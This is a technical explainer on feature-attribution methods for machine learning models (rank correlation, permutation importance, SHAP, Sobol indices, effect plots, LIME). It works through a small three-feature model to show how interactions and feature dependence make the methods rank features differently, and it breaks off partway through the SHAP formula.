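# Concise and complete feature-attribution explanations of machine learning models

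## What feature attributions report, and what makes one concise or complete

Feature attribution methods explain the output of a machine learning model by giving each input a share of the credit. A model here is a function that an algorithm has fitted to data. It takes a list of input values, called features, and returns a number, the prediction. A house-price model might take floor area, location and year of construction and return a price. A lending model might take age and income and return the probability that an applicant will default. An attribution is a number for how much one feature contributed to the output, by some stated rule. Most methods produce additive explanations, which give each feature one number and allow the reader to add the numbers up.

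The rule has to come with the number. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reviewed 105 works and concluded that no method is free of assumptions: each depends on choices such as what to compare the input with and what it means for a feature to be missing. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 1 would mean that two methods put the features in the same order.)

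A local explanation accounts for one prediction, for example why the model priced this house at $400,000. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over a whole dataset or input space. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) describes global methods as summarising average behaviour, so a global explanation can be right on average and wrong about this house. "Global importance" can also mean two things, which *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) separates: how much a feature makes the predictions vary, and how much it reduces the model's error. A feature can change the predictions a lot without making them more accurate.

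### Interaction and dependence

People call features "interdependent" in two different situations. One is an interaction, which is a property of the model in which the joint effect of two or more features differs from the sum of their separate effects. The chapter *Feature Interaction* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning gives an example with house prices. The model predicts 150,000 for a small house in a bad location. Making the house big adds 100,000, and moving the small house to a good location adds 50,000. A big house in a good location would come to 300,000 if the effects added, but the model with an interaction predicts 400,000. The extra 100,000 cannot be attributed to size or location alone, because it appears only when the house is both big and in a good location. The part of a feature's influence that does not depend on the other features is its main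 effect, and the order of an interaction is the number of features involved, here two.

Dependence between features is a property of the data and exists whether or not anyone trains a model. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) uses house prices as an example. Ocean proximity helps predict the price on its own, but longitude and latitude can replace it because they determine whether a house is near the ocean. A model can add strongly dependent features without any interaction between them, and it can multiply two features that are independent in the data.

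Interactions and correlations between features are easy to confuse because their effects on predictive power can cancel. König and colleagues give an example with a target Y = X1 + X2 + c·X1·X2, where both features follow a normal distribution with variance 1. With c = 0 and no correlation, each feature alone explains half the variance of Y, and together they explain all of it. With c = √6 and a correlation of 0.5, the same is true, because the interaction adds exactly as much as the overlap between the features takes away. Someone who sees only how well each subset of features predicts Y cannot tell the two cases apart.

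### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model computes f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model has eight possible inputs.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | 2·x2·x3 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 3 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | 3 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
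| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | 1 |

The outputs average 0. Their squares are 9 in four rows and 1 in the other four, so the variance is 40/8 = 5. The x1 term contributes 1 of this, and the product term, which is always +2 or −2, contributes 4. Fumagalli and colleagues state that, in general, when features are independent, the variance of the output is the sum of one piece for each main effect and each interaction. When features are dependent, the pieces overlap and may not add up to the total variance.

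Neither x2 nor x3 has a main effect, because the product term averages to zero over either feature when the other is held at +1 or −1. An analyst who varied one feature at a time and averaged over the rest would find an effect only for x1, which accounts for a fifth of the variance, and would conclude that x2 and x3 do nothing.

### Knowing only some of the features

To measure what a feature contributed, one compares the model's output with and without it. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the comparison usually relies on a value function v(S), the model's expected output when only the features in a set S are known. The two common versions differ in how they fill in the values of the other features.

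The interventional version keeps the known features at their actual values and draws the absent ones from background data (a set of reference inputs), whatever the known values happen to be:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The observational version draws the absent features only from cases that match the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

When the features are independent, as in the small model, the two agree. For the input (+1, +1, +1), where f is 3, the values are:

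| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 |
| x1 and x3 | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | 2 |
| all three | 3 |

Learning x2 alone changes nothing. Learning it when x3 is already known raises the expected output by 2.

The two versions can differ when features are dependent. Suppose the data include a fourth feature, x4, which does not appear in the formula but equals x1 nine times out of ten. If we know only that x4 = +1, the interventional value is still 0, because x4 has no effect on f. The observational value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, because x4 is good evidence about x1.

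Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Interventional attributions gave body mass index no credit, while observational ones gave it some because it correlates with features in the model. Chen and colleagues point out that this can expose a model that relies on proxies for a sensitive feature its builders excluded, though some critics regard it as a plain error. Interventional attributions also have a drawback, because they break the link between features and so evaluate the model on inputs that could not occur, such as an oceanfront house with the coordinates of a desert town.

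Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational attributions depends on the purpose, and they ran a test for each. For a model of loan default, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution and then set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average value. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more, which matters to an applicant who wants to change the model's decision. In the second test, they simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a lasso, a linear model that keeps only a few features. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. I think this result is weaker support for observational attributions, because they also found that an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, spreads the credit by itself. The loan test is the relevant one for describing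 what a given model does, and it favours interventional attributions.

### Two meanings of "complete"

In much of the technical literature, completeness means that the attributions add up to a specified total. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines this total as the output at the input minus the output at a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes attributions of this kind as "a complete account of function change". In methods that average over background data, the total is the prediction minus the average prediction. Game theorists call the property efficiency, which is the better name because "complete" also ordinarily means leaving nothing out.

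*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) uses the ordinary meaning of completeness, by which an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. A full list of a neural network's parameters and operations would be perfectly complete in this sense, but useless to nearly everyone. ResNet, an image classifier the paper cites, has about 50 million parameters and performs some ten billion operations per image.

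Attributions can satisfy efficiency without being complete in this sense. At (+1, +1, +1), the small model's output is 3 above its average. Crediting x1 with 1 and splitting the product term's 2 equally between x2 and x3 gives attributions of 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 3 as efficiency requires. A different model, g = x1 + x2 + x3, has the same output at this input, the same average of 0 and the same attributions. Yet if x2 changes to −1, f drops to −1 while g drops only to 1. If x3 also changes to −1, f returns to 3 and g falls to −1. The two models agree on only two of the eight inputs, and a reader cannot tell from the attributions which model produced them.

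The sum of the attributions does not determine each feature's share. For the model x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey compute attributions of ½ and ½ against the reference point (0, 0), and 0 and 1 against the reference point (1, 0). Both pairs correctly sum to 1, but they describe different comparisons.

*What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) proves a limit on how much of the missing information a different way of dividing the credit can recover. The limit applies to semivalues, a large family of rules that includes the Shapley value behind the popular SHAP method. A semivalue averages what a feature adds to groups of other features, with weights that depend only on the size of the group. Describing a value function on d features takes 2^d − 1 numbers, but all semivalues together determine only d² − d + 1 of them. With three features, that is all seven, although any single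 semivalue returns only three numbers. With 20 features, it is 381 out of more than a million.

Attributions can fail to show interactions even in a model with only four features. With features of ±1 as before, one of Fried's constructions becomes the model (a − d)·(b − c), which expands to ab + cd − ac − bd. At the input where all four features are +1, each feature belongs to one pair with a positive effect and one with a negative effect of the same size, so every semivalue gives all four features an attribution of zero. These attributions have the right sum, because the output and the average output are both 0. Changing any one feature leaves the output at 0, but changing a and b together raises it to 4.

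One remedy is to give a pair of features a single attribution instead of dividing the credit between them. Tsang and colleagues argue for this in *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020), using the example y = x1·x2 + x3, which has the same form as the small model. Applied to f at (+1, +1, +1), this gives 1 to x1 and 2 to the pair x2 and x3. The total is still 3, and the explanation is one entry shorter, but it now shows that x2 and x3 act together.

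### Soundness

An explanation can also be wrong in what it does include. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), which tested explanations of a music recommender on its users, distinguishes this failing from incompleteness using two terms from formal logic. Soundness is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). Describing a complicated model through a simpler set of rules reduces soundness, while describing only some of the model's reasoning reduces completeness.

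For the small model, "x1 adds its own value to the output" is sound but incomplete. "Each of the three features adds its own value" mentions every feature but is false about two of them. The attributions 1, 1 and 1 are sound as a report of how a rule divided 3 units of credit. But a reader who takes the 1 beside x2 to mean that x2 raises the output by itself draws an unsound conclusion from a correct number, and the list contains nothing to rule out that reading.

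*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, likewise treats correctness and completeness as separate qualities, and adds compactness, the size of the explanation, as another. It also distinguishes completeness about a model's internal workings from completeness about its outputs. A simple formula that reproduced every prediction of a large network would be complete about the outputs but would not describe the network's internal steps. Feature attributions concern the outputs, so it is fair to expect only that kind of completeness from them.

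### How long a complete explanation can get

A concise explanation has few elements for the reader to take in. An additive explanation of d features has d elements. A complete explanation may need an element for every group of features that could have a joint effect, and there are 2^d − 1 such groups, including single features.

| Features | Single effects | Pairs | Triples | All possible effects |
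|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,575 |

A large number of features makes attributions hard to compute as well as hard to read. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact Shapley values at about 20 features, because the calculation requires evaluating the value function for every subset of features.

*Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) shows both extremes on one prediction of high demand for rental bikes. The additive explanation is short but puzzling, because winter and humidity count in favour of demand and a medium temperature counts against it. An exhaustive explanation of the same prediction covers all 1,024 subsets of the features (including the empty one) and has 751 non-zero values, and temperature appears in both strong positive and strong negative interactions.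 Xu and colleagues trace most of the demand to two groups of features: the day was dry and relatively warm for winter, and it was a Saturday with little wind. Being warm for winter depends on both temperature and season, so no single-feature score can express it.

A particular model may have far fewer non-zero effects than the number possible. Only two of the seven possible effects in the small model are non-zero, so two statements describe it fully: x1 adds its own value, and x2 and x3 together add 2 when their signs match and subtract 2 when they differ. This explanation is sound and complete, and it is shorter than the additive one. A purely additive model with 20 features needs only 20 entries. The bike model, however, has 751 non-zero values for a single prediction, so anyone who shortens its explanation has to choose what to leave out.

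## Summarising a whole model with rank correlations, average attributions and effect plots

A global summary condenses a model's behaviour over a dataset into one or two numbers, or a curve, for each feature. A rank correlation gives each feature a single signed number. Importance scores, such as permutation importance and the mean absolute SHAP value, give the size of a feature's effect without its sign. Sobol indices use two numbers per feature, and effect plots use a curve. All of these summaries average over the dataset, but they treat interactions differently. For the model f = x1 + 2·x2·x3, they rank the three features in three different ways.

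### Rank correlation

To compute a rank correlation, an analyst runs the model on every row of a dataset, ranks the outputs from lowest to highest, ranks the values of one feature in the same way, and correlates the two lists of ranks. With R for rank and sd for standard deviation, Spearman's version is

ρ_j = cov( R(X_j), R(f(X)) ) / ( sd(R(X_j)) · sd(R(f(X))) )

Tied values share their average rank. A coefficient of 1 means the output always rises as the feature rises, and −1 means it always falls as the feature rises.

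The small model's outputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, each occurring twice. The outputs and their ranks (1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5) are both evenly spaced, so the rank correlation equals the ordinary correlation. The covariance of x1 with f is 1 and their standard deviations are 1 and √5, so their correlation is 1/√5, or about 0.45. For x2 and x3 the correlation with f is 0.

The zeros occur because opposite effects cancel. Raising x2 from −1 to +1 raises the output by 4 when x3 is +1 and lowers it by 4 when x3 is −1, and the two cases are equally common. Effects can also cancel across a single feature's range. If a model predicts high risk for both very low and very high blood pressure, the rank correlation between blood pressure and predicted risk may be close to 0. The coefficient captures only the part of a feature's influence that runs in one direction on average.

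A rank correlation also does not measure the size of an effect in the model's units. For example, x1 gets a coefficient of 1 in both the model x1 and the model 1,000·x1. This helps with classifiers, because the coefficient is the same whether the output is a probability or its log-odds.

Sensitivity analysts, who study how uncertain inputs affect a simulation's output, often use a partial rank correlation instead. They convert every column to ranks, use linear regression to remove the other features' influence from the feature being studied and from the output, and correlate what remains. This helps with proxies such as x4. Suppose again that the data include x4, which is absent from the formula but equals x1 nine times out of ten. Its rank correlation with the output is 0.36, but its partial rank correlation is 0, because x4 adds nothing once x1 is known.

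Partial rank correlation does not recover interactions. The small model still gives 0.45, 0 and 0, because a linear regression on x3 removes nothing from the product term. Partial rank correlation can also hide differences in effect size. In the additive model x1 + 2·x2, the ordinary coefficients are 0.45 and 0.89, but both partial coefficients are 1, because once one feature's effect is removed, the output follows the other exactly.

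### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature becomes uninformative. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. The analyst measures the model's error, shuffles one column of the data so that its values no longer match their rows, and measures the error again. SLDS LMU's *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, a set of university lecture slides, defines the score as a difference averaged over m shuffles:

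PFI_j = average error after shuffling column j − original error

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) instead divide the error after shuffling by the original error. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the error.

For the small model, suppose the true outcome is exactly f, so the original error is 0. Shuffling x1 changes its value in half the rows, on average. Each change moves the prediction by 2, for a squared error of 4, so the average squared error is 2. Shuffling x2 or x3 also changes the value in half the rows, but each change moves the prediction by 4, for a squared error of 16 and an average of 8. The importances are therefore 2, 8 and 8. The ratio is undefined here because the original error is 0. If the outcome also contained random noise with variance 1,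 the ratios would be 3, 9 and 9.

Permutation importance therefore finds the two features that rank correlation misses. It does not show the direction of their effects, or that x2 and x3 act together. The scores are also not shares of a total. They add up to 18, while shuffling all three columns at once produces an error of only 10. The sum is larger because the product term counts in full for both x2 and x3.

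Like interventional attributions, permutation importance relies on unrealistic inputs when features are dependent. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) illustrates this with two features whose correlation is 0.9. Shuffling one of them creates many rows in which one value is high and the other low, and the model has to extrapolate from its training data for these rows.

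Conditional permutation avoids most of this extrapolation by shuffling a feature only among rows with similar values of the features it correlates with. But it understates the importance of features that have close substitutes. In the small model with x4 added, ordinary permutation still gives x1 a score of 2, while shuffling x1 only among rows with the same x4 gives 0.72, although the formula has not changed. Zhu and Apley regard this understatement as no less serious than the extrapolation. Which matters more depends on the purpose. The lower score is appropriate for deciding whether to keep collecting x1 when x4 is already available, but not for describing the formula.

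A permutation score also describes only one fitted model, so it can show that the model uses a feature but not that the feature is necessary for good prediction. Fisher and colleagues point out that many models may predict a dataset almost equally well while relying on different features. They propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type whose error is close to that of a reference model.

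### Mean absolute SHAP value

SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features, giving each its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known. To summarise a model, analysts compute these values for m rows, discard the signs and take the mean. In the notation of Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, the importance of feature j is

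I_j = (1/m) · Σ_i |φ_ij|

where φ_ij is the SHAP value of feature j in row i.

In the small model, the SHAP value of x1 is x1, and x2 and x3 each receive x2·x3, which is half of the product term. All three values are +1 or −1 in every row, so each feature's mean absolute SHAP value is 1. The analyst has to take absolute values before averaging because the signed values average 0 for all three features.

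Mean absolute SHAP value has become a standard way to rank features. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score built on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, orders its predictors this way, using 50,041 people held out of training. The developers also added predictors in the order of such a ranking to see how many the score needed. Accuracy was best with 35 predictors (an area under the ROC curve of 0.856, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the first 21 came within 0.007 of that value. This accuracy test, run separately from the ranking, justifies the shorter list.

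A low score alone does not justify removing a feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a two-feature model whose data lie on a ring. The first feature has a SHAP value of exactly 0 at every data point, yet the output visibly depends on it. Interventional SHAP also evaluates the model at points off the ring, and the paper sets the outputs there so that the first feature's contributions cancel on the ring.

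Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values, which is unnecessary when the features are already independent. They prove that a feature whose SHAP value is 0 at every point in the resulting larger range of inputs has no effect on the model there, and that removing a feature with a small mean absolute SHAP value changes the predictions little. Rank correlation has no such guarantee, since it is 0 for x2 even though the features are independent. The guarantee also applies to the model (a − d)·(b − c), in which all four features have an attribution of 0 at one input but a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5 over all sixteen inputs.

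Observational attributions can still credit features that the model ignores, even after averaging. In the small model with x4 added, the mean absolute observational attributions are 0.68 for x1 and 0.4 for x4, while the interventional ones remain 1 and 0.

Some methods apply the Shapley calculation to a property of the whole model instead of averaging over single predictions. SAGE, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, divides the model's predictive performance among its features. For the small model under squared error, it credits x1, x2 and x3 in the ratio 1:2:2. Sarpong and Commey warn that even such a score is not automatically a good criterion for choosing features, because the best subset depends on what the analyst wants it to do.

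### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices describe how much of the variance of a model's output comes from each feature. Ilya Sobol introduced them in 1993, and Homma and Saltelli added the total index in 1996, according to *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021). The two indices for feature j are

first-order: S_j = Var( E[ f(X) | X_j ] ) / Var( f(X) )

total: T_j = E[ Var( f(X) | all features except X_j ) ] / Var( f(X) )

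The first-order index measures how much the average prediction varies with the feature. The total index measures how much variance remains when every other feature is known.

The small model's variance is 5, of which x1 contributes 1 and the product term 4. The first-order indices of x1, x2 and x3 are 0.2, 0 and 0. The last two are 0 because knowing only x2 or only x3 leaves the average output at 0. The total indices are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, because the product term keeps its full variance when x2 or x3 is the only unknown feature.

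The gap between a feature's two indices measures its interactions. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) states that, when features are independent, close indices mean a feature has no interactions and a large gap means it has strong ones. Here x1 has no gap, and x2 and x3 have gaps of 0.8. The indices do not show which features interact with each other. If x2 interacted with x3 and x4 interacted with x5, all four would have gaps, and a reader could not work out the pairs.

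*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) recommends the first-order index for ranking inputs and the total index for deciding that an input has no influence. An engineer who could measure only one input of the small model precisely should choose x1, since knowing x2 or x3 alone does not reduce the output's variance on average. But fixing x2 and x3 because their first-order indices are 0 would discard 80% of the variance.

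In this model, the first-order indices add up to 0.2 and the total indices to 1.8, because the first-order indices leave out the interaction and the total indices count it twice. Shapley effects, another set of variance-based indices, count each interaction once by dividing it equally among its features. Here they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that readers can interpret them as percentages of the output's variance. But Shapley effects don't reveal interactions the way the gap between first-order and total indices does. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), they cannot distinguish an interaction in the model from dependence in the data.

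Dependence makes the Sobol indices hard to interpret too. For a model that returns x1, when the data also contain x4, the first-order indices are 1 for x1 and 0.64 for x4, which add up to more than the whole variance. The total indices are 0.36 and 0, which add up to much less. Zhu and Apley show how misleading this can be with a linear model in which two important features are strongly correlated and a third, independent feature has a small coefficient. As the correlation approaches 1, the total indices of the two important features fall to 0, and the third feature ranks first.

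### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects plots

Effect plots show the shape of a feature's influence, such as a threshold or a curve that rises and then falls. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction when the analyst sets one feature to a chosen value in every row and leaves the other features as they are:

PD_j(x) = E[ f(x, X_rest) ]

In the small model, the plot rises from −1 to +1 for x1 and is flat at 0 for x2 and x3. When features are independent, the variance of a feature's curve is the numerator of its first-order Sobol index, so both the plot and the index leave out the product term. The plot improves on rank correlation for a U-shaped effect, which it shows as a U, but it cannot show an effect whose sign depends on another feature. Drawing a separate line for each row would reveal this dependence, because half the lines for x2 would rise by 4 and half would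 fall by 4.

Partial dependence has the same weakness as permutation importance when features are correlated. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates this with 200 points close to the line x2 = x1. Computing the partial dependence at x1 = 0.3 means pairing that value with every x2 in the data, including values far from 0.3, where the model has no training examples nearby.

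An alternative is to average the predictions only over rows where x1 is close to 0.3. Apley calls the result a marginal plot. It avoids combinations of feature values far from the data, but it mixes the effects of correlated features. If the model is x1 + x2 and the two features are almost equal, the marginal plot for x1 has a slope of about 2 instead of the correct 1, because x2 rises with x1. In the small model with x4 added, the marginal plot for x4 slopes upward even though the model ignores x4.

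Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots solve both problems by averaging small changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. The formula for a smooth model is

ALE_j(x) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂x_j | X_j = z ] dz − constant

with the integral running from the feature's lowest value up to x. In practice, the analyst divides the feature's range into intervals that hold about equally many rows. For each row in an interval, the analyst moves the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge, keeps the row's other values, and records the change in the prediction. Averaging these changes within each interval and adding up the averages from left to right gives the curve, which the analyst then shifts so that its mean is 0. The other features keep values that occur together with this part of the range, so the model need not extrapolate far. They also stay fixed during each small move, so their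 effects do not leak into the curve. For x1 + x2 the slope is 1, as it should be.

ALE plots still show averages. In the small model, moving x2 from −1 to +1 raises the prediction by 4 in half the rows and lowers it by 4 in the other half, so the ALE curve is also flat. Both kinds of plot have a two-feature version, which would show the joint effect of x2 and x3 as a surface with two high and two low corners, but the analyst has to know which pair to plot.

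Zhu and Apley's 2025 measure keeps the individual changes instead of averaging them first. It accumulates them along paths through the data to give a set of curves for each feature, then takes the variance of the whole set. Rises and falls no longer cancel, and the result is comparable to a total Sobol index. In their tests, when the model could extrapolate reliably, the measure ranked features much as permutation and SHAP scores did, with a fraction of the computation. When the model extrapolated poorly, it was more reliable than those scores. It is again a single number that doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect.

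### Why one model has three rankings

| Summary | x1 | x2 | x3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | x1 first |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | x1 first |
| Rise in partial dependence or ALE plot | 2 | 0 | 0 | x1 first |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1 | 1 | 1 | three-way tie |
| Total Sobol index | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | x1 last |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 8 | 8 | x1 last |

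These numbers are exact, and they differ because each method treats the product term differently. Rank correlation, the first-order index and the effect plots first average over the other features, which removes the term. SHAP divides the term between x2 and x3. Permutation importance and the total index count the whole term for each of them. With independent features and a perfectly fitted model, permutation importance under squared error is exactly twice the total index before division by the variance, so the two rank the features identically.

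The coefficient of 2 causes the tie in the SHAP scores but not their disagreement with permutation importance. For the model x1 + 1.5·x2·x3, the mean absolute SHAP values are 1, 0.75 and 0.75, which rank x1 first, while the permutation importances are 2, 4.5 and 4.5, which rank it last. This difference is partly due to squaring, which gives more weight to large changes. The number of features in an interaction also matters, because SHAP would give each of four features a quarter of a four-way product, whereas the total index would count the whole product four times, once for each feature.

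Widely used tools also disagree in this way. Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?*, trained 82 models on 41 datasets and ranked each model's features with six explanation tools. For one model, trained on the wdbc dataset, the rank correlations between the tools were close to 0. Anyone who calls a feature "the most important" therefore needs to name the measure, and preferably the question it answers.

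### When a rank correlation is enough

A rank correlation loses little information when a model is nearly additive and each feature's effect runs in one direction. For x1 + 2·x2, the coefficients 0.45 and 0.89 rank the features correctly, and their squares, 0.2 and 0.8, equal both the first-order and the total Sobol indices. An analyst can check whether a model comes close to meeting these conditions by comparing the two Sobol indices for each feature and looking for changes of direction in the effect plots.

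It is also useful for screening many features, because it needs only one prediction per row. It needs no model at all if the analyst correlates the features with the recorded outcome. Linja, Hämäläinen and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Discovery from Atomic Structures using Feature Importances*, did this with descriptions of molecules and a metal nanoparticle that had between 1,100 and 5,400 features. They chose Spearman's coefficient as one of two scoring methods because it had been among the best two in their earlier experiments. The other was the mean absolute slope of the model's output with respect to each feature. Screening by correlation is safer for deciding what to examine first than what to delete, since x2 and x3 would fail the screen.

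Unlike an importance score, a rank correlation shows the direction of a relationship. For example, it can show that higher income goes with lower predicted risk of default, which a reader can check against experience. A mean absolute SHAP value for income cannot show this. If income correlates with other features, a partial rank correlation is a better basis for the claim.

### Reading several summaries together

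An early study from 2020 on whether developers benefit from more than one summary is now mainly of historical interest. In *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues first interviewed ten machine learning developers about how they used explanation tools. All ten used rankings by mean absolute attribution in their work, although some knew that the average could hide rare features with a large influence.

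Seven of the ten returned for the main study. Each spent about an hour with a model, first with the usual SHAP ranking and then with four rankings side by side. Besides the mean absolute value, the researchers ranked features by three other statistics of their SHAP values:

- the range, from the lowest value to the highest, which picks out features with an extreme effect on at least a few people
- the typical range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which ignores the extremes
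- the frequency in the top three, which is the share of people for whom the feature is among the three with the largest absolute values

Four participants saw a model trained on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The other three saw a model of mortality risk trained on a US health survey. In the income model, capital gain ranked third by mean absolute attribution, at 0.73, but it was in the top three for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean but second by range, because a few people had extremely large losses.

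Five of the seven participants looked for features that were ranked differently across the rankings and investigated why. One traced the high mean of capital gain to outliers. Another investigated a feature from the top-three ranking and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which was probably a missing or mistyped value. Participants also became less certain of what the models had learned. The researchers had hoped for this because the single ranking had encouraged overconfidence. One participant no longer knew which of the four rankings to trust. The most common complaint was that comparing them would take too much time.

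The study shows that extra rankings can prompt useful checks, but not that they make people's understanding more accurate, because the researchers did not score the answers. The study also had only seven participants, all experienced, and everyone saw the single ranking first, so some of the added doubt might have come from looking at the same model a second time.

In the small model, the SHAP value of each feature is +1 in half the rows and −1 in the other half, so all four of Okeson and colleagues' statistics are identical for x1, x2 and x3, and more statistics of the same attributions would not separate them. To do that, an analyst has to compare each feature's attributions with its own values. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score AI systems' answers during training, reports the correlation between each feature and its SHAP values alongside measures of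 magnitude and rank. In the small model, this correlation is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2 and x3, which shows that only x1 has a consistent direction.

Kim and colleagues turned the idea into a table. They select the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fit a linear surrogate, a weighted sum that approximates the model's predictions. The table lists each feature's SHAP score beside its coefficient and a confidence interval, and gives the share of the model's variance that the surrogate reproduces. For the small model, the SHAP scores would be 1, 1 and 1, and the standardised coefficients 0.45, 0 and 0. The share reproduced would be 0.2, so readers could see that the coefficients account for only a fifth of the variance.

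The table was tested with random forests on seven real datasets. For a power plant's output, every selected feature had a clear direction, and the surrogate reproduced 98% of the variance. For bike rentals, 36% of the selected features had no clear direction on average, and the surrogate reproduced only 40%. A ranking by SHAP value would not have shown this difference.

Even a complete table of this kind gives only one direction per feature for the whole dataset. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measured what this loses, using features extracted from the internal activity of a language model. The researchers switched features off in 100 sentences and compared the changes in output with each sentence's own SHAP values and with averaged SHAP values. The sentence's own values predicted the direction of the changes better. They also seemed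 better at ranking the features by importance, but this advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features active in the sentence.

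## Explaining one prediction with LIME or SHAP

LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for explaining a single prediction. Both only require running the model on chosen inputs, and both produce additive explanations. They treat interactions differently because they compare the input with different alternatives and weight them differently.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near one input with a short weighted sum. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

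1. Perturb: make many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image.
2. Query: run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Weight: give more weight to copies that are closer to the original input.
4. Fit: find the short weighted sum that best reproduces the recorded outputs, and report its coefficients.

As a formula, the explanation of model f at input x is the linear model g that minimises

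Σ_z π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), in which D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. With a small σ, only the closest copies matter.

The last term, Ω(g), penalises long explanations. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to 0 when g uses at most K words and to infinity when it uses more. The analyst therefore controls concision by choosing K before seeing the explanation, and a model that relies on 40 features gets an explanation of the same length as one that relies on ten. To explain an image classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues used ten patches. Testing every possible set of K features would take too long, so the algorithm picks K features with a lasso and then refits their coefficients by least squares.

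A short list of influential words can be enough to expose a fault in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction featured the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader could see from the explanation that the classifier would fail on other texts, even without the exact coefficients or any interactions.

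Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well g fits the altered copies and showing the reader the result.

### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) computes its attributions from the value function v(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known. It also has four steps:

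1. Start with no features known, so that the expected output is the average prediction.
2. Reveal the features one at a time, in some order, until the expected output equals the prediction.
3. Credit each feature with the change in expected output at the moment of its own arrival.
4. Repeat this for every possible order and average each feature's credits.

The result is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. With M features, the value for feature i is

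φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

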